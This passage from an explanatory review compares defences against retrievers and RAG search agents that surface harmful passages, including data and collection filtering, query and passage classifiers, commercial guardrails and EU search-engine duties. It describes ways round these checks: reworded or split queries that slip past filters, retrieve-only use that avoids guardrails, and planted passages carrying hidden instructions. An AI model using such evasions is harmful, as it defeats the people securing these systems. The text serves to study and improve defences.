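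Yang and colleagues had similar success with a smaller change. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies harmful queries and penalised the model for moving towards it. Within 200 training steps, its queries were as safe as those of the model without search training, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

Commercial models were also less affected than the open ones in the web-page experiment. Nawal and colleagues found that strongly opposing pages raised the average harmfulness score by only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, which had already refused most of the requests without them. The increase was larger for two Gemini models, at 0.39 and 0.61 points.

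This reply weakens the case for aligning retrievers. If a chatbot's language model reliably refuses even when given the worst passages in the collection, a safer retriever adds little to the safety of its answers. But the reply doesn't weaken the argument about testing, because a developer can only find out whether the model is that reliable by testing it with such passages. The successful training methods also support that argument, because both trained the model while it was searching.

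A better language model also can't protect users of the many search tools that show retrieved passages directly instead of using a model to answer. In these tools, the retriever's own behaviour matters most. The same is true of a RAG system that displays its sources beside the answer, since a user could read a harmful passage even if the language model refused to summarise it.

### How other researchers have responded

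Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite the 2025 study among earlier work on how retrieval weakens safety, and extend that work. They object that previous studies did not control what the retrieved documents contained, so they separated their four conditions. The criticism is only partly fair to BehnamGhader and colleagues, who counted the harmful passages each model received but did not compare them with related passages that lacked the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser neither endorse nor dispute the call for safer retrievers. Their suggested safety measures for RAG systems include several kinds of filter, but not a retriever with its own safety training.

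BehnamGhader and colleagues themselves used AdvBench-IR as a benchmark for LLM2Vec-Gen, and Liu and colleagues used it for ULME. Both groups treat a low score as an improvement, so they accept that an embedding model should be bad at finding harmful passages. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* reaches a related conclusion about the dangers of retrieval but does not cite the 2025 study.

There appears to have been no public debate about the recommendations, and no public response from the developers of the retrievers.

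## Filtering, and what developers and search providers do

BehnamGhader and colleagues asked for retrievers that cannot serve malicious requests. Others have proposed filtering, which leaves the retriever as it is and removes harmful material elsewhere in the system. Filtering is a useful comparison because companies already offer filters, and a developer can add one without retraining the retriever.

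A developer can filter the language model's training text, the collection the retriever searches, the user's query, or the retrieved passages before the language model receives them. Suppose a bank runs a RAG assistant over its internal documents, including a manual that teaches staff how criminals open accounts with stolen identity papers. An employee planning a fraud asks the assistant for the steps.

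### Training data

If the bank's language model had not been trained on any text about identity fraud, it would struggle to describe the method from memory. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea on biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. The stricter filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training.

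The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous biology and did about as well as before on unrelated subjects. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text.

This protection largely disappears when the missing information is supplied with the question. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the abstract. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract. Similarly, the bank's assistant could read the manual and explain the fraud, even if its training data had left that information out.

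Circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, did stop the filtered models from using the abstracts, but it failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues add that when a search tool can find the harmful information, a person could use the tool directly, so the language model probably adds little. In that case, the problem lies with the retriever.

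In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training a model to do badly on the unwanted subject, using medical research as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data as a model made with filtering alone. This is valuable for models that anyone can download and retrain, but the employee at the bank doesn't need to retrain anything.

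The blocklist also removed a lot of harmless text, as O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of removing too much. In the last phase of training, it removed 9.36% of documents, while a more careful classifier would have removed only 4.96%. By the classifier's standard, nearly half of the removals were mistakes.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concedes that it is hard to filter information that has both good and bad uses. It suggests that a company could give the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, objects that whoever controls the same filters can use them to suppress any information they choose.

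### The searchable collection

If a developer removes a harmful document from the collection, no retriever can return it. Filtering therefore still works when a user switches to a better retriever, whereas a safety-aligned embedder does not. The hard part is recognising which documents to remove.

Nawal and colleagues ran LlamaGuard-3-8B, the classifier that the 2025 study also used, on 1,498 real web pages about harmful acts. The classifier received each page without the harmful request. It flagged 39.4% of the pages that strongly enabled the act and 18.8% of those that strongly opposed it. In a second test, on 577 of the pages in these two groups, the figures rose to 53.7% and 37.0%, probably because the researchers presented the pages differently.

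These results suggest that AdvBench-IR is a poor test of such a filter. BehnamGhader and colleagues used LlamaGuard to verify that their passages were harmful, so a filter built on LlamaGuard would look almost perfect on that benchmark. It performs much worse on real pages, whose purpose is rarely as clear as that of a synthetic article.

LlamaGuard wrongly flagged only 0.4% of 488 unrelated pages that answered trivia questions. The wrongly blocked material is mostly text that discusses a harmful act in order to prevent it, such as a police warning or the bank's manual. When a filter removes a warning, people who read search results directly lose useful information. In a RAG system, removing it may be partly beneficial, since warnings can also make a language model's answers more harmful.

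The bank's manual would probably pass the filter. If it did not, the fraud team would lose a document it needs. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies avoid this problem by keeping sensitive material in a separate database that the language model can consult only for trusted users. The bank could likewise restrict the manual to its fraud team. Someone would still have to sort the documents, but a mistake would matter less because the right people would still have access.

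Companies also filter collections for personal data, the other concern in the 2025 paper. AWS's *Guidance for Securing Sensitive Data in RAG Applications Using Amazon Bedrock* describes a system that gives each document a severity rating, quarantines those rated 3 or higher, and makes only the remaining, redacted documents searchable. This could keep a customer's address out of a company's own search tool, but it offers no protection when a malicious user runs a retriever over an unredacted collection.

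### The query

The employee's request is the easiest part of the process to catch, because its purpose is explicit. In their second test, Nawal and colleagues gave LlamaGuard the user's message alone, the page alone, and both together. They then replaced the harmful request with a neutral instruction to summarise the same page. The table gives the percentage of cases LlamaGuard flagged.

| User's message and page | Message alone (%) | Page alone (%) | Both together (%) |
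|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, relevant page | 97.1 | 45.6 | 86.1 |
| Neutral request for a summary, same page | 0.0 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| Trivia question, page with the answer | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

A filter that checked only the message caught nearly all of the harmful requests and blocked none of the trivia questions. With the 8B version of LLM2Vec-Gen, 45.0% of harmful queries still succeeded. The two tests used different requests, but the gap is so large that a query filter is probably a much better defence against plainly worded harmful requests.

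The filter can miss a request that has been reworded. If the employee asks the assistant to summarise the manual's chapter on opening accounts, the query contains nothing to flag. LLM2Vec-Gen probably has the same weakness.

A classifier that received the request and the page together caught fewer cases than the better of the two separate checks, for both harmful requests (86.1% against 97.1%) and neutral ones (35.0% against 45.6%). A developer would do better to run the two checks separately and block a case if either one flags it. By these figures, that would catch at least 97.1% of the harmful requests and 45.6% of the neutral ones, and it would wrongly block at most 0.4% of the trivia cases. It would also block over a third of the pages that strongly oppose the harmful act.

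Harmless passages can also confuse a query filter. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), She, Peterson and colleagues gave five classifiers 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with Wikipedia text attached. The added text changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. A single document was enough to cause most of the effect. Developers can avoid this problem by checking the query before attaching any passages.

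In a search agent, the language model can refuse a harmful request before any query reaches a filter. Nawal and colleagues gave 11 models 296 harmful requests and an optional tool for fetching web pages. Qwen2.5-3B used the tool for 85.1% of the requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 26.7%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 8.1% and o4-mini for 1.4%. These are all older models, but their rates vary too much for a developer to assume that a language model will refuse before it searches.

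### The retrieved passages

The last point at which a filter can block the manual is after the retriever has found it. A filter here checks only a handful of passages, but it runs on every search, which adds delay. If it classifies the passages without using the query, it also makes much the same mistakes as a filter on the whole collection.

Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COMPASS*, compared this kind of filter with a query filter. They built search agents from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and used a much larger language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to block either unsafe queries or unsafe passages. They tested the agents on three sets of harmful requests, including WildTeaming, in which the requests are disguised with role-play and other tricks. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over the two models.

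| System | RRB and StrongREJECT (%) | WildTeaming (%) | Average of all three sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | 16.4 | 64.7 | 32.5 |
| Search agent without a filter | 24.1 | 71.0 | 39.7 |
| Search agent with query filter | 21.0 | 54.0 | 32.0 |
| Search agent with passage filter | 21.7 | 58.0 | 33.8 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that filters provide only partial protection, since about a third of the answers were still harmful. This slightly understates how well the filters worked. The same language models gave harmful answers 32.5% of the time without any search, so on average both filters removed most or all of the harm that searching had added. Filtering queries or passages can't be expected to prevent harmful answers that a model would give without searching.

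The filters did worse than their average on RRB and StrongREJECT, where the query filter removed only about 40% of the added harm and the passage filter about 30%. Shen and colleagues point out that an agent can split a harmful request into searches that each look innocent. At the bank, it might search for the documents a new customer must show and then for how staff check them. Neither the queries nor the passages would look dangerous, but an answer combining the passages could be.

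The filters only slightly lowered average accuracy on three sets of ordinary questions, by about 0.3 points for the query filter and 1 point for the passage filter. Retraining the agents reduced harm more than either filter did. The average rate of harmful answers after retraining was 22.4% with Zhan and colleagues' method and 16.3% with Shen and colleagues' own method.

A developer could also summarize the passages instead of blocking them, though a faithful summary of the manual would still describe the fraud. When Nawal and colleagues replaced each page with a factual summary of about 400 words, the harm the pages added fell by about a third, from 0.92 to 0.58 points on their five-point scale.

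Most of the other filters for retrieved passages listed in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) are meant for passages that an attacker has planted, or that mislead the language model or carry hidden instructions, so they may not work against malicious retrieval at all. *Through the Stealth Lens* (2025), for example, describes a filter that removes passages with an unusually strong influence on the answer. It assumes that harmless passages outnumber the planted ones and agree with each other. In the 2025 experiment with language models, almost nine in ten of the retrieved passages were harmful, so harmless passages would not have been the majority that the filter needs.

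That filter also removed at least one passage from 24% of the harmless sets and lowered accuracy on them by 4–6%.

### What developers' tools check

Commercial tools differ on whether they check retrieved passages. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building applications on language models, offers safety filters called guardrails. According to AWS's *Query a knowledge base and generate responses based off the retrieved data*, guardrails check the user's input and the generated answer, but not the retrieved passages.

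When Nawal and colleagues checked answers with LlamaGuard, the share of harmful answers fell from 46.4% to 5.1%. But the false-positive rate was 21–25%, compared with 7–9% when the language models had received no page. Bedrock uses its own filters, so its figures may differ.

Bedrock can also return passages without generating an answer, and AWS's *Query a knowledge base and retrieve data* describes the same limit for these searches. There is no answer to check, so the guardrail covers only the query. If the employee at the bank words the query innocently, the guardrail would not stop the manual from appearing. Bedrock's standard guardrails therefore protect least against the direct use of a retriever, which is the use that most concerned BehnamGhader and colleagues.

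AWS has since introduced a way to run a safety check at any step of an agent's work, which could include the step after retrieval (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). The check returns scores for severity and confidence, and the developer decides whether to block, retry or carry on. AWS also lets developers attach a guardrail to its newer agentic search, though it doesn't specify in its description of that setting whether the guardrail covers the retrieved passages.

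NVIDIA's library *NeMo Guardrails* has a separate category of guardrails, called retrieval rails, that can reject a retrieved passage before the language model receives it. In an example from NVIDIA, an older version of LlamaGuard scans the retrieved text and the answers. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* explains how developers can send retrieved text to the library for checking.

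These tools partly do what BehnamGhader and colleagues wanted retrievers to do themselves. A retrieval rail that worked well would keep harmful passages from the user and let ordinary ones through. But developers have to set up the check, choose a classifier and decide how strict to be. The filter also leaves the retriever unchanged, so anyone who can reach it directly avoids the protection.

### Legal duties of search services

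On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, reports that this was a first for an AI chatbot. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and counted it as a search engine because it answers users' prompts, including by searching the web.

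The designation applies to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The company must assess and reduce the systemic risks from its service and algorithms, including the spread of illegal content. Designated companies must also pay for a yearly independent audit, set up a compliance function and give regulators access to data, according to Out-Law News' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

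This duty is in one respect closer to the 2025 paper's concerns than a guardrail on prompts and answers, because it covers the service's algorithms. In a chatbot that searches the web, these include whatever selects and ranks the pages. A risk assessment that tested only the language model would omit that selection and ranking.

But the law does not require a safer retriever, so OpenAI could try to reduce the risk with a filter, a better-trained language model or a change to its ranking. Illegal content is also a narrower category than the harmful text in AdvBench-IR, since an account of how criminals open bank accounts may be legal to publish. The duties fall on very large services, so they would not apply to the bank's internal assistant or to someone who downloads a retriever to search a private collection.
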